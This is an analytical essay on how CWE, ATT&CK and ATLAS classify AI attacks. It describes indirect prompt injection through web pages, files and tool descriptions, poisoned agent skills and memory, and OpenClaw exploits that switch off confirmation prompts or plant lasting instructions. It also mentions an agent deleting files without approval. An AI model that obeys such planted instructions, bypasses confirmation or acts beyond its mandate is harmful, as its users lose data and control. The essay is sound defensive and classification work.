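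The figure of 29 is a poor guide to how common prompt injection is. One of MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 is a library that uses a language model to write database queries, where an attacker could use prompt injection to run Python code. MITRE records this as a chain that starts with CWE-1427 and ends with CWE-94, code injection, so an analyst who records only the last step will leave out prompt injection. The rise since August may also partly reflect analysts getting used to CWE-1427, which is fairly new.

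### Thirteen ordinary weaknesses and four new ones

CWE's maintainers have managed to fit many AI vulnerabilities into existing categories. In version 4.20 of CWE's AI view, 13 of the 17 weaknesses also occur in products without AI. They include missing authorization, cross-site scripting (where an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's code) and path traversal (where an attacker uses a file path to leave the folder a program is supposed to stay in). According to CWE, many public reports of AI vulnerabilities describe common mistakes in the software around the model.

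One of the 13, CWE-502, is a good example of an old category that can absorb a new attack. It covers products that rebuild stored objects from untrusted data without checking them. Developers often share trained models as files in Python's pickle format, and a program that opens such a file may run code hidden inside it. The fix is the same as for any other pickle file, which is to refuse files from untrusted sources or use a format that cannot contain code, even though a model that takes over the computer of whoever downloads it may sound like a new threat. If malicious models had their own category, maintainers would have had to write the same advice again, and some developers would have missed the existing tools.

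The four AI-specific weaknesses are less alike. CWE-1039 concerns recognition systems that fail to handle inputs altered to fool them, such as an image edited so that the system sees a different object. CWE-1426 concerns products that do not properly check what a generative model produces. CWE-1427 covers prompting, and CWE-1434, which MITRE added in September 2025, covers insecure settings for running a model. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the output is. A bad temperature is a configuration mistake, and CWE's maintainers might have filed it as one, but general advice on configuration would not help a developer find the temperature at which a particular model starts making too many errors.

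An attack or weakness can be unique to AI and still fit an older entry. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* advises analysts to consider whether a weakness is unique to AI, but adds that a broad existing class might apply even then. The maintainers were not fully consistent about the boundary between AI-specific and general weaknesses. In version 4.20, three of the four AI-specific weaknesses also appear in the group for general software weaknesses, so adding the two groups gives 20 instead of 17. These counts apply only to 4.20 because MITRE changed which weaknesses belong to the general group in version 5.0.

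Of the risks that the view files under old categories, "Excessive Agency" fits least well in its category, CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges). The two overlap a good deal. If an agent can delete files but only needs to read them, the developer should take away the permission to delete, as with any other program. But OWASP's term also covers autonomy. An agent that tidies a folder needs permission to delete files, but it can still do damage if it deletes 500 of them without asking anyone. The fix is to require a person's approval, which a developer who reads only the definition of CWE-250 might not think of.

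### When attackers use AI as a tool

In the cases so far, the AI system was the target. ATT&CK's maintainers more often have to classify attacks in which criminals use AI against ordinary targets, for example to write phishing emails. In version 19, they added a technique for this, *Generate Content* (MITRE, 2026), which applies whether or not the attacker used AI. It includes material that attackers make themselves, get from third parties or produce with AI tools. Its two sub-techniques cover written and audio-visual content.

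This suits defenders because an employee who receives a false invoice usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and should confirm the payment through another channel either way. MITRE also gives the same advice for all such content. Attackers prepare it outside the target's network, where the target cannot prevent or easily see it, so MITRE recommends looking for related stages of the attack, such as the attacker's first entry. If MITRE had created a separate technique for AI-written emails, analysts would often have had to guess which emails belonged there, making the counts unreliable.

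The drawback is that nobody can tell from a count of Generate Content whether attackers are using more AI. Analysts could record whether AI was used in a separate field, with "unknown" as an option. They could then count the cases where they know the answer, and the main category would not depend on guesses.

Generate Content is also a broad category. The only real case on MITRE's page is a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to document the services they had found, the passwords they had stolen and the progress of the attack. The case fits the definition, which includes content that supports an attacker's operations. But the attackers used the documentation themselves and deceived nobody with it, so it has little in common with a phishing email, and staff training or email filters would not have helped.

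MITRE made the opposite choice for research on targets. ATT&CK already had a technique for searching public websites for information about targets, but version 19 added a separate one for asking a public AI model. According to MITRE's *Query Public AI Services*, the hacking group Kimsuky has used language models to find think tanks and experts worth targeting, and the group APT42 has used them to look for official email addresses. The advice for targets is as limited as it is for Generate Content, so that advice is no reason for a separate technique.

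A better reason for a separate technique is that the company running the model can see the activity. It has a record of the questions and can close the account. Anthropic closed the 832 accounts it mapped onto ATT&CK, and a separate technique gives providers like it a place to report what they find. Anthropic's mapping also suggests that the older categories can describe a great deal of AI-assisted crime, since the accounts' activities covered all 14 tactics and 482 of the more specific entries. However, Anthropic chose accounts whose methods it knew in enough detail to map, so the result is weak evidence of how often such activity falls outside ATT&CK.

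Prompt injection appears in ATT&CK mainly as an example of something broader. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, includes a new technique for hiding content with characters that computers process but screens do not show. One listed use is hiding prompt injections in emails and documents. Filing them under this broader technique works well because a scanner for invisible characters will find the hidden content whether it is a prompt or ordinary malicious code. The scanner will miss text hidden another way, such as in white letters on a white page.

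ATLAS has a separate technique for AI-made fakes. MITRE's *Generate Deepfakes* acknowledges that people have long been able to manipulate media, but explains that generative AI reduces the skill and effort required and makes it possible to alter video or sound in real time. ATLAS covers only attacks that involve AI, so it had no general forgery category under which to file deepfakes. The technique also includes deepfakes used against biometric identity checks, which confirming a payment by telephone does not stop. The same fake video can therefore reasonably belong to an AI-specific category in one catalogue and a general one in another.

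MITRE has not adopted a general rule of filing new attacks under existing categories. For version 20, in October 2026, it announced further "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and a new entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

### A test for absorbing or adding

The successful cases of absorption have something in common. The advice in the old category was still good advice for the new attack. Maintainers can turn this into three questions:

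1. Do the fixes for the old category also work against the new attack?
2. Do the same tests and monitoring methods find it?
3. Is the same team responsible for dealing with it?

If all three answers are yes, the maintainers should file the attack under the existing category, even if it looks new. If any answer is no, the attack needs at least a subcategory with its own advice. A subcategory is enough if the old definition still fits and some of the old advice helps. If most of the old advice would mislead people, a separate category is better.

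The question about fixes should have the most weight, because a wrong answer leaves developers relying on a defence that doesn't work. A wrong answer about the team usually causes a delay, as the report goes to people who have to pass it on. Companies also divide work differently, and in a small one the same developer may do everything, so the question about the team should seldom decide a case alone.

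Maintainers should answer the first question by applying the old category's highest-rated fix to a realistic example of the new attack. Refusing untrusted pickle files stops the malicious model file, but removing dangerous characters doesn't stop the hidden command on a web page. Comparing definitions would have been less informative, because the hidden command fits the definition of command injection fairly easily.

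One objection to classifying by fix is that fixes change. If somebody builds a model that reliably separates instructions from data, prompt injection will become much more like SQL injection, and maintainers will have to reorganise their categories. CWE's preference for classifying by behaviour is safer in this respect, but the two approaches can be combined. Maintainers can use the test to decide whether an attack gets its own entry, and use behaviour to decide which parent the entry goes under. If the fixes change, they can rewrite the advice and keep the identifier, so old records remain valid.

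The test also depends on knowing which fixes work, and nobody may have a fix for an attack that is a few days old. The answer to the first question is then "unknown", and maintainers can file the attack provisionally under the nearest category and state that the usual fixes may not apply. This is better than leaving analysts without a code, provided that the warning is prominent. CWE-1427 has such a warning for indirect injection, but it is in the mapping notes, which a developer looking for a fix has little reason to read.

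### Indirect prompt injection

If CWE's maintainers wanted CWE-1427 to cover all indirect prompt injection, they would have to remove the guidance to file some of these cases elsewhere.

The highest-rated fix fails for the web page, as it would for most emails and documents. It works in a few cases, such as the file name in Windsurf, where a developer could restrict what a name may contain. Limits on what the agent can do while it reads outside text work more generally, but MITRE does not include them in the measures it recommends in CWE-1427.

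Detection methods carry over in part. MITRE recommends trying known injection techniques on the product and repeating each test several times, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. Testers can do the same for indirect injection, but must plant the text in web pages, files and calendar entries instead of typing it into the chat box. Monitoring changes more. David C recommends logging the model's tool use as well as its input and output, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may show up as failed tool calls.

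Responsibility also shifts. The programmer who writes the prompt can take some steps against direct injection, but the person who designs the system or administers its accounts often decides whether an agent may open private files while it browses the web.

Since the main fix fails, indirect injection should have its own CWE entry. The existing alternatives don't quite fit. CWE-349 covers mixing trusted and untrusted data, but an agent that summarises web pages has to mix them. CWE-250 covers unnecessary privileges, but an email assistant may need both to read messages from strangers and to open its owner's files, and the danger comes from having both privileges at once. CWE-441, the confused deputy, is the closest. A new entry under it might cover products in which a model can use privileges that the source of its input does not have. This definition would direct developers to the permissions,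 where they can do most about the problem. The maintainers could link the new entry to CWE-1427 with the "Overlaps" relation.

ATLAS does not need a similar change. It already has a sub-technique for indirect injection, and its parent category describes what the attacker does, which is to get a model to follow planted instructions. That description fits both direct and indirect injection, so the parent category does not suggest a wrong fix.

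### A poisoned agent tool

The answers for a poisoned tool depend on what the attacker did to it. If the tool's own code copies the user's files, companies can defend against it as they would against other malicious software, by checking publishers, allowing only approved versions and running the tool where it cannot reach other files. Scanners can look for the harmful code, and the team that vets other outside software can vet the tool. All three answers are yes here, so maintainers should file the attack under an existing category. CWE already has entries for embedded malicious code and for reliance on an insufficiently trustworthy component.

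The attacker might instead leave the code harmless and hide instructions in the tool's description, which the agent reads to learn how to use the tool. A scanner that looks for harmful code will miss them. Checking the publisher still helps, but a reviewer also has to read the description, and limits on the agent's privileges become the main protection. The attack therefore belongs with indirect prompt injection.

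In a third version, the attacker tampers with the data that a legitimate tool retrieves, so vetting the tool does not help. ATLAS lists this technique as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. Zenity, a security company that contributed to the ATLAS update that introduced it, describes attackers placing malicious or inaccurate content where an agent's tools will retrieve it, and includes prompt injection among the methods.

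This technique combines two attacks that need different defences. If the planted content contains instructions, the defences against indirect injection apply. But an attacker could also replace the bank account number in a supplier's file, and the agent would pay the wrong person while correctly following its owner's instructions. Separating instructions from data would not prevent this, and a monitor looking for suspicious commands would not detect it, because the attacker gave no commands. The owner would have to check the number against another source. By the test, the planted instructions belong under indirect injection, while the false account number needs a category for corrupted data.

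## How much evidence a new category needs, and how soon to publish it

Once maintainers decide that an attack needs its own category, they must then decide when to publish that category. Suppose a research paper describes how an attacker could plant a false bank account number in the data an agent reads, but nobody has yet caught a criminal doing it. The maintainers could publish a category immediately or wait for real cases.

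Publishing a category early gives people a shared name for the attack. A bank that sees the attack can look up what others have reported, and a company that hasn't seen it can check whether its own agents are exposed. But the taxonomy's maintainers are working from one or two examples and have to guess which features matter. If the only paper is about payments, they may define the category as payment fraud and leave out attacks that change a delivery address or a dose of medicine.

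Waiting gives a taxonomy's maintainers more examples to draw a new category's boundary from, but in the meantime analysts file each case wherever it seems to fit. Before CWE-1427 existed, CWE's guidance was to file most prompt injections under command injection, and some related flaws under code injection and output encoding. Anyone who wants a history of prompt injection now has to search all three entries.

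Publishing a new category early often makes mistakes in the records easier to repair. Suppose analysts see 20 cases a month and the maintainers need six months to get the category's boundary right. If the maintainers publish at the start, most of the 120 cases will be under one identifier, and somebody can recheck them in a few days. If they wait, the same cases may be spread among 3,000 records in older categories, and somebody will have to read all 3,000 to find them. Publishing early helps less if the first boundary is too narrow, because some cases will still be scattered among the older categories. Other people will also have built detection rules and training courses on the early definition, and the maintainers cannot correct those.

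### Literary warrant

Librarians have argued about a similar question for over a century. In 1911 the English librarian E. Wyndham Hulme proposed what became known as literary warrant. *Methods of Knowledge Organization (KO)* summarises the principle as choosing classes according to the literature to be classified. A library with no books on a subject doesn't need a class for it, even if the class would fit logically in the scheme. According to Barité's *Towards a General Conception of Warrants* (2019), Hulme treated literary warrant as a test of whether a heading was valid.

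The rule is harder to apply than it sounds because people disagree about what counts as literature. *Literary warrant (and other kinds of warrant)* explains that Hulme relied on the titles of books, while a later British group relied on the terms that specialists in a subject used. Others have proposed different kinds of warrant, such as user warrant, which justifies a class by what users look for. Barité counts more than twenty kinds of warrant.

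Maintainers of a risk taxonomy must decide what evidence justifies a new category. The paper on false account numbers justifies one today if published research is enough, but not if only real attacks count. Repeated requests from defenders for a name might be another justification, although people also ask for a single name for what turns out to be several different problems.

### Observed attacks and ATLAS's three levels

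ATT&CK relies mainly on real attacks, and MITRE describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". According to MITRE, the biggest change in the October 2026 release was better coverage of recent adversary activity, including attacks on American water utilities. The part of ATT&CK on company networks now draws on 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns, so a defender who reads about a technique there can usually assume that somebody has used it.

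This standard works less well for attacks on AI systems. Companies have only recently given agents access to email and files, so there are fewer incidents to learn from. A victim may also never find out that hidden text caused a leak. If ATLAS accepted only techniques that criminals had already used, the first victims of each new method would have no category to consult.

ATLAS therefore accepts weaker evidence and labels it. In version 5.0.0 of its data, released in September 2025, MITRE added a field called "Technique Maturity" with three levels:

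- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in a red team exercise, where testers play the part of attackers.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used the technique in a real incident.

The false account number would start as feasible. It would become demonstrated if testers at a bank used it to fool a working payment agent, and realized after the first real theft. ATT&CK normally wouldn't list it until that theft.

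The field lets teams with different needs use the same catalogue. A team designing an agent that will run for years may want to consider every feasible attack, while a team with one analyst may start with the realized ones. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since added a filter to the ATLAS website for this purpose.

The levels measure only the strongest evidence so far, so a technique used in one incident has the same level, realized, as one used in a thousand. A technique cannot drop to a lower level. It stays realized even if developers fix the flaw everywhere, because the definition covers any technique an attacker has ever used. A technique may also stay at demonstrated even though attackers have used it, because victims have not reported the attacks.

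### Fourteen entries from one company

ATLAS needed such a field because it was moving into areas with few known incidents. In the same release, MITRE added the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques written specifically for agents, which it developed with Zenity.

Several techniques describe how an attacker prepares. In *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, an attacker finds out which tools and data an agent can use, or which events trigger it. If an agent acts on every incoming email, an attacker can target it by sending one. Other techniques involve stealing passwords. An agent may store passwords for other services in its configuration, or a company may have left some in documents that the agent can search.

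In *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an attacker causes lasting effects by planting false information or instructions either in an agent's memory, where they affect later conversations, or in a single long conversation. The effects of *Modify AI Agent Configuration* last longer still, because a change to a shared configuration file affects every agent that uses it. Ending the conversation and deleting the malicious message removes neither the altered memory nor the altered file. This is a good reason to create separate categories, even without many real cases.

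Zenity took the entries from its own open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, which draws on its research and other published work. Hulme might have accepted this literature as warrant for the categories. But Zenity sells security for agents and benefits if companies worry about them. Its categories could still be right, and it probably knows more about these attacks than most, but its commercial interest makes the evidence labels more important, because they let a reader tell a company's experiment from a crime.

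### The OpenClaw investigation

The agent categories got an early trial in the case of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. It became very popular within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, and researchers soon began reporting ways to attack it. MITRE (2026) investigated four of these cases and mapped them to ATLAS:

1. On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services and, by typing requests into the chat, take full control of the container in which the agent ran.
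2. On 26 January, researchers showed how to hide a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a public registry. They also made the skill look trustworthy, and its downloads passed 4,000 within an hour.
3. On 1 February, a researcher reported that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker switch off the agent's requests for confirmation and run commands on the computer itself.
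4. On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could make the agent run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's later prompts, through which an attacker could send it new commands.

MITRE published its report on 9 February, six days after the last case. It could move this quickly partly because many of the categories already existed. Five of the techniques in its table, including context poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration, come from the set that Zenity had helped write. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft threat model dated 4 February, is based on ATLAS, so the project and its outside investigators could describe the attacks in the same terms.

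MITRE also reported seven new techniques, which it called unique to OpenClaw. That is a weak reason for adding general categories, because a case study or a vulnerability record would usually be enough for an attack that works on only one product. But the report also says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with their being unique. Many of them are also described in general terms. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, for example, could happen with any agent that can delete files. The better justification for adding the techniques is probably that OpenClaw drew attention to attacks that other agents would also face.

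Of the techniques in the table, MITRE rates software supply chain compromise and data theft through an agent's tools as realized, most of the others as demonstrated, and none as merely feasible. All four cases came from researchers, so the realized ratings must rest on other incidents.

MITRE lists the countermeasures for three techniques as "Still Under Investigation". One of these techniques, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, had then been in ATLAS for about five months. Publishing a category before anyone knows the fix is still useful because defenders can at least watch the configuration file for changes. The maintainers may have to move the category once they know the fix.

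### Monthly releases

The investigation was the first of what MITRE calls rapid response reports. By May 2026, MITRE had also moved ATLAS to monthly releases to get updates to defenders faster. ATT&CK, by contrast, had its two main releases of 2026 in April and October, so a technique that just missed the first had to wait half a year. With monthly releases, an ATLAS maintainer who is unsure about a boundary can wait one more month for evidence without much harm.

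Maintainers can also immediately publish a rapid report that describes each step of the attack, and leave the category for a later release. Defenders then learn about the attack before maintainers have to define the category.

Frequent releases make more work for the people who use them. A company that maps its defences to ATLAS may have to recheck that mapping twelve times a year. Many will not, so two companies that both say they use ATLAS may be using versions released several months apart. A new category should probably still appear quickly, but changes to existing definitions can wait and come out together.

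### Why more techniques need not mean more danger

ATLAS had 30 techniques at its launch, according to MITRE ATLAS's *June 2021* (2021). By September 2025 it had 66. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for November 2025, and the data file that MITRE (2026) released on 27 May 2026 contains 101. MITRE added about 0.7 techniques a month over the first four years and about 4.4 a month over the next eight months.

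A catalogue grows when somebody writes entries for it, so this sixfold increase doesn't show that attackers are inventing techniques six times as fast. The agent techniques arrived together because Zenity and MITRE finished them together, and companies that contributed to ATLAS later had better tools for submitting proposals. By contrast, MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021), from the catalogue's first months, records two new case studies but still 30 techniques, because the existing categories were enough to describe the new cases.

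Finer distinctions also raise the total number of entries. *Discover AI Agent Configuration* has three sub-techniques, which cover the agent's data sources, its tools and the events that start it. That makes four entries, although MITRE could have described the same behaviour in one.

Some published figures count techniques and sub-techniques together. The training organisation EC-Council gives a count of 170 techniques in mid-2026, which probably includes sub-techniques. If so, it should be compared with the 112 entries ATLAS had in September 2025 (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques), which gives growth of 52%. Techniques alone grew by 53%, from 66 to 101. Comparing the 170 with only the 66 techniques would put growth at 158%.

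The number of case studies in MITRE's ATLAS has grown at least as fast as the number of categories. ATLAS had 3.6 entries for every case study in June 2021, 3.4 in September 2025 and, if EC-Council's figures are comparable, 3.0 in mid-2026. The growth in case studies is only weak evidence of real attacks, since many of them describe the work of researchers.

The danger may still be growing, since agents with access to files and passwords give attackers more targets. To find out whether attacks are increasing, an analyst would do better to count real incidents, or the techniques that move from demonstrated to realized each year.

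Counts of how often a technique appears need similar care. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says MITRE looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. Prompt injection and the use of an agent's tools were among the most common. If most attacks rely on a few techniques, it makes sense to defend against those first. But there were only four cases, all from researchers, so the result mainly reflects what researchers chose to try. MITRE also suggests using maturity as a rough guide to how likely an attack is in practice. Maturity can separate attacks that have happened from those that have not, without showing which of the former are more likely.

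### CWE-1426, a category published early

CWE can publish a category before the evidence is complete, as it did with CWE-1426, the entry for unchecked output from generative models. A product might put a chatbot's answer on a web page without checking it for code, and any code in the answer would then run in a visitor's browser.

Members of CWE's AI working group wrote the entry *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* in June and July 2024, and CWE published it on 16 July. The entry explains that the group's leaders and many of its members decided, "for purposes of timeliness", to publish quickly and add to it later. CWE also admits that there might not be enough detailed real examples to find patterns of weakness. The entry was premature by Hulme's test, but developers were already building products on generative AI models and needed advice.

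CWE dealt with this by separating two uses of the category. Developers can read the entry and follow its advice, such as giving the model's output no special privileges. But CWE marks assigning real vulnerabilities to the category as "discouraged", because CWE may still make major changes to the entry and people often misinterpret it. The entry lists older categories for analysts to use instead.

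This is a sensible compromise for a new category, but it has lasted a long time. In version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, CWE still discouraged analysts from using the entry. The entry's change history since 2024 lists only updates to its links with other entries and to a field on whether the weakness arises by itself or follows from another. In July 2026, GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* still listed it as discouraged and incomplete.

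Some of the advice has gone out of date. CWE-1426 recommends CWE-77, command injection, for most cases of prompt injection. That was reasonable in July 2024, but four months later CWE published CWE-1427 for prompt injection. In version 4.20, the older entry still pointed to CWE-77 and did not list CWE-1427 among its suggestions.

Despite the warning, GCVE lists three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426, compared with 29 under CWE-1427 by November. Microsoft reported one of the three, which let an attacker bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. The other two concern an AI plugin for the messaging platform Mattermost. In the first, the plugin failed to restrict which sites the model could contact, so an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data. In the second, it failed to enforce access permissions, so users could find out when other people had read a channel.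 The description of that second flaw does not mention a model's output, and CWE's entry for missing authorization looks like a better fit. This is the kind of mistake CWE warned about, though three cases are too few to measure how often analysts make it.

However, discouraging use makes the entry harder to improve, because CWE needs real examples and analysts who follow its guidance will file them elsewhere. Other catalogues may also have little to connect to a category that few people use. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, has an entry for the weakness, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, but links no defensive techniques to it.

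CWE took more time over CWE-1461, a hardware weakness added in version 5.0. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) describes how a working group refined the entry's scope, examples and relation to existing entries through long discussion and review. That is preferable when developers can wait. With generative AI, developers were already making the mistakes, so publishing CWE-1426 early was defensible, but it lacked a deadline for reviewing it again.

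### A procedure for provisional categories

A maintainer can combine the best parts of these approaches in four steps.

1. **Publish the category as provisional.** Give it a permanent identifier and put its status in a field that software can read. Let analysts assign it as a second code, next to the closest established category. Microsoft filed its flaw under CWE-1426 and a broader entry in this way. The headline counts can use the established category while examples of the new one accumulate.
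2. **State the evidence.** ATLAS's three levels are a good start. Adding the number of independent cases and the date of the latest would show whether an attack is common and whether it still happens.
3. **Set a review date and name who is responsible.** Six months is reasonable for a fast-moving subject. CWE 5.0 lets maintainers attach a version and release date to a note, and NIST puts the year in the identifier of its taxonomy. The draft it published in November 2026, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), has the identifier SP 2400-102 E2026. Such dates tell readers how old the advice is, but they don't oblige anyone to update it.
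4. **Write down in advance what would lead to promotion or withdrawal.** A category might become permanent after five cases in at least two products, provided that two analysts working separately agree on most of them. It might be a candidate for withdrawal if two years pass without a second case, or if most cases turn out to fit an older category whose fixes work.

The numbers in the last step are a matter of judgement and should depend on what the taxonomy is for. ATLAS could promote a technique after convincing demonstrations, since its users want to prepare for attacks that have not happened yet. A database that counts incidents should require real incidents. A possible attack with very serious consequences may deserve a provisional category based on a single paper, but that category should still go through the later steps, because the seriousness of the attack does not make the category's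 boundary any clearer.

Small teams and volunteers will sometimes miss a review. When they do, the category should stay in place with a visible notice that the review is overdue, because withdrawing it automatically would be unfair to analysts who had used it correctly.

With a review every six months, CWE's maintainers would have returned to CWE-1426 in January 2025, two months after publishing CWE-1427, and could have corrected the advice on prompt injection. In July 2026 they would have found three vulnerabilities filed under the entry, at least one of them apparently by mistake. That is too little evidence to promote the entry under the conditions above, but enough to keep it. They could have added the Mattermost permissions flaw as an example of what does not belong there, and set the next review for January 2027.

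## Splitting a category that has grown too broad

A category can pass its reviews and become too broad later, as analysts file more attacks under it. This happened to Defense Evasion, the ATT&CK tactic that MITRE replaced with Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19, on 28 April 2026. Companies whose products use ATT&CK codes have since described how the change affected their customers' records, so the split is a good guide for anyone considering splitting prompt injection.

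### Signs that a split is due

The best reason to split a category is that its cases call for different responses from defenders. Defense Evasion covered both attackers who disguise a malicious program as part of Windows and attackers who switch off the antivirus software. For a disguised program, D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) recommends that analysts compare events from several sources to confirm that there is an attack. If the antivirus is off, it recommends that they contain the attack immediately and check whether they can still trust the affected tool.

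Detection also differs, because analysts have to pick the disguised program's events out from thousands of harmless ones, whereas a tool that is off may produce no events, so they have to notice that events are missing. D3 Security, which sells software for investigating alerts, thinks most teams have not invested in detecting missing events. For attacks that exploit flaws in security products, MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) suggests looking for suspicious interactions with the product followed by a crash.

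Maintainers should also review a category when a large share of all cases end up in it. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster of ATT&CK, lists 42 techniques under Defense Evasion and 31 under Discovery, the next largest tactic. Defense Evasion had grown to 47 techniques by 2025, according to Y-Security's *TA0005 Defense Evasion*. Lambert and Foss wrote in *Defense evasion* that the security company Red Canary detected more threats related to this tactic than to any other. A manager can do little with this finding, because nearly every attacker tries to avoid being caught.

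Defense Evasion grew partly because of its old definition. Unlike a typical tactic, it covered more than one stage of an attack, and MITRE included techniques from other tactics if they also helped attackers get around defences. Many techniques do, so the category was bound to keep growing.

A category's size alone is not a reason to split it. If most of a company's cases are phishing emails, and the same filter and training work against all of them, the company gains nothing by dividing them.

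Analysts may notice that a category is too broad before the maintainers do. If several teams write "antivirus off" in the comments next to Defense Evasion, they probably need a category that the taxonomy lacks. Maintainers can collect and compare these private labels. If the teams all divide the category in roughly the same way, the maintainers can adopt that division, but if each team divides it differently, a split would suit only some of them.

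### Reasons to leave a category whole

Smaller categories have less reliable counts. If cases occur independently, chance typically moves a yearly count by about its square root. A category with 100 cases a year will therefore vary by about 10, or 10%, even if attackers change nothing. If maintainers split it into four equal parts, each part has 25 cases and varies by about 5, or 20%. The real variation is usually larger, because one criminal group may attack many companies in the same month.

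Splitting a category also makes classification harder. An analyst who sees that an attacker avoided detection can record Defense Evasion, but must know how the attacker did it to choose between the new tactics. The attack report may not include this detail, and two analysts may interpret the same report differently.

A split also creates work for people who maintain links to the taxonomy. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* links ATT&CK to the security controls in NIST's catalogue, using a mapping from another MITRE centre. Of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in version 20, 144 are missing from that mapping. The Defense Evasion split explains at most some of these gaps, because MITRE adds techniques in every release, but each new code has no links to controls until someone adds them.

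Maintainers can avoid much of this by adding sub-categories and keeping the parent. MITRE did so in the same release, in ATT&CK's section on industrial control systems. Remote System Discovery kept its identifier, T0846, and gained three sub-techniques for different ways of finding machines on a network. Old records under T0846 are still correct, and an analyst who doesn't know which method the attacker used can still record the parent.

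MITRE could not do quite the same with Defense Evasion, because ATT&CK has no level between tactics and techniques. But one technique, *Impair Defenses* (T1562), already covered many of the cases in question, including attacks on firewalls, antivirus software and the tools that record what attackers do. Before version 19, a team could have tracked such attacks by counting T1562, though it would have missed some that came under other techniques, such as those in which an attacker installs a false security certificate. The split therefore helps most where managers look at charts by tactic, and less where teams already worked with individual techniques.

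### Where MITRE drew the line

MITRE announced the split well in advance. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, published in October 2025, still uses the name Impair Defenses for the second tactic. MITRE explained its reasons in a March 2026 blog post and published a crosswalk with the release. Users had about six months to prepare, although they could not start changing codes until MITRE had settled them.

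Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for customers of its security software, describes the split as one by the attacker's intent. MITRE's *Stealth* covers attackers who conceal what they do without modifying security controls or compromising the feeds that monitoring depends on, while *Defense Impairment* covers direct interference with defensive systems. Intent is hard to observe, but an analyst can also use these definitions to check whether the attacker changed anything that belongs to the defence.

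This works for most cases, but some techniques end up in surprising places:

- Clearing the Windows event log is Defense Impairment, while deleting the history of typed commands is Stealth. Both remove traces of the attack. Stopping the computer from recording typed commands in the first place is Defense Impairment again.
- Signing malicious software with a stolen certificate is Defense Impairment, while copying the details of somebody else's signature is Stealth.
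- Showing a false "protected" icon after switching off the antivirus is Defense Impairment, although the icon itself is a disguise.

An analyst is unlikely to guess all of these choices from the names of the tactics, although MITRE can defend each one. For example, a stolen certificate undermines a check that the defender relies on, whereas a copied signature fails that check and fools only people who do not look closely.

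In one case the definitions conflict. Exploitation for Stealth (T1211) includes exploiting a flaw to suppress logging, which should belong to the Defense Impairment tactic according to the definition of Stealth. MITRE created Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) for flaws that attackers use to damage defences. A rule that detects an attacker suppressing logs this way could go under either technique, and D3 Security advises users to review each rule they had mapped to T1211.

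D3 Security and Positive Technologies both wrote that some techniques appear under both new tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. But MITRE's lists from April and May 2026 have 30 techniques under Stealth, 18 under Defense Impairment, and none under both. The two companies may have relied on an earlier plan. A single attack could still be counted twice if it involves techniques from both lists. For example, an attacker might disguise a program as a Windows tool and then use it to stop the antivirus.

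A few techniques went to neither list and, according to Elastic, moved to Execution (running malicious code), Lateral Movement (getting from one machine to another) or Privilege Escalation (gaining more access). MITRE also gave new codes to the sub-techniques of T1562 that it did not merge into T1685. For example, the code for tampering with a firewall changed from T1562.004 to T1686.

Stealth is about a third smaller than Defense Evasion was in 2025, but it may still be too broad. It includes Social Engineering, in which an attacker might telephone a help desk and talk an employee into resetting a password. According to D3 Security, defenders detect this by looking for a suspicious contact followed by an unusual action that the user authorised, which has little in common with finding a disguised program. MITRE therefore has grounds for another split under the test of different detection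 and response, though it made none in October 2026 and still had 15 tactics for company networks in version 20.

Even the maintainers missed some references to the old category. In May 2026, the description of Valid Accounts, a technique under Stealth, still listed Defense Evasion as one of the attacker's possible goals.

### An old code with a new meaning

MITRE reused the old category's identifier, TA0005, for Stealth and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. Most of the techniques in the old category are about hiding, so reusing TA0005 spared users a lot of editing. For example, a rule that detects disguised programs should keep the identifier TA0005 after the split.

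The split causes problems in stored data. Elastic's software raises an alert when a detection rule matches, and each alert keeps its own copy of the rule's ATT&CK codes. If a customer moves a rule from Defense Evasion to Defense Impairment, only new alerts get the new code. Old alerts keep TA0005 in its original sense of Defense Evasion. A search for TA0005 therefore returns old alerts about attackers who hid or switched something off, together with new alerts about attackers who hid.

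Filtering by date does not fully solve this. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to change their own by hand and may take months. Until they do, those rules still produce alerts with the old meaning. On a given day in June, one rule might use TA0005 for Defense Evasion and another for Stealth.

Elastic's alerts also store the tactic's name, so its customers can separate the two meanings by searching for "Defense Evasion" or "Stealth". This reverses the usual advice to rely on the identifier because names change. A company that stored the identifier without the name cannot separate them this way. If it recorded the version of ATT&CK, an analyst can look up the old meaning, since MITRE's *Version History* links to earlier copies of the website.

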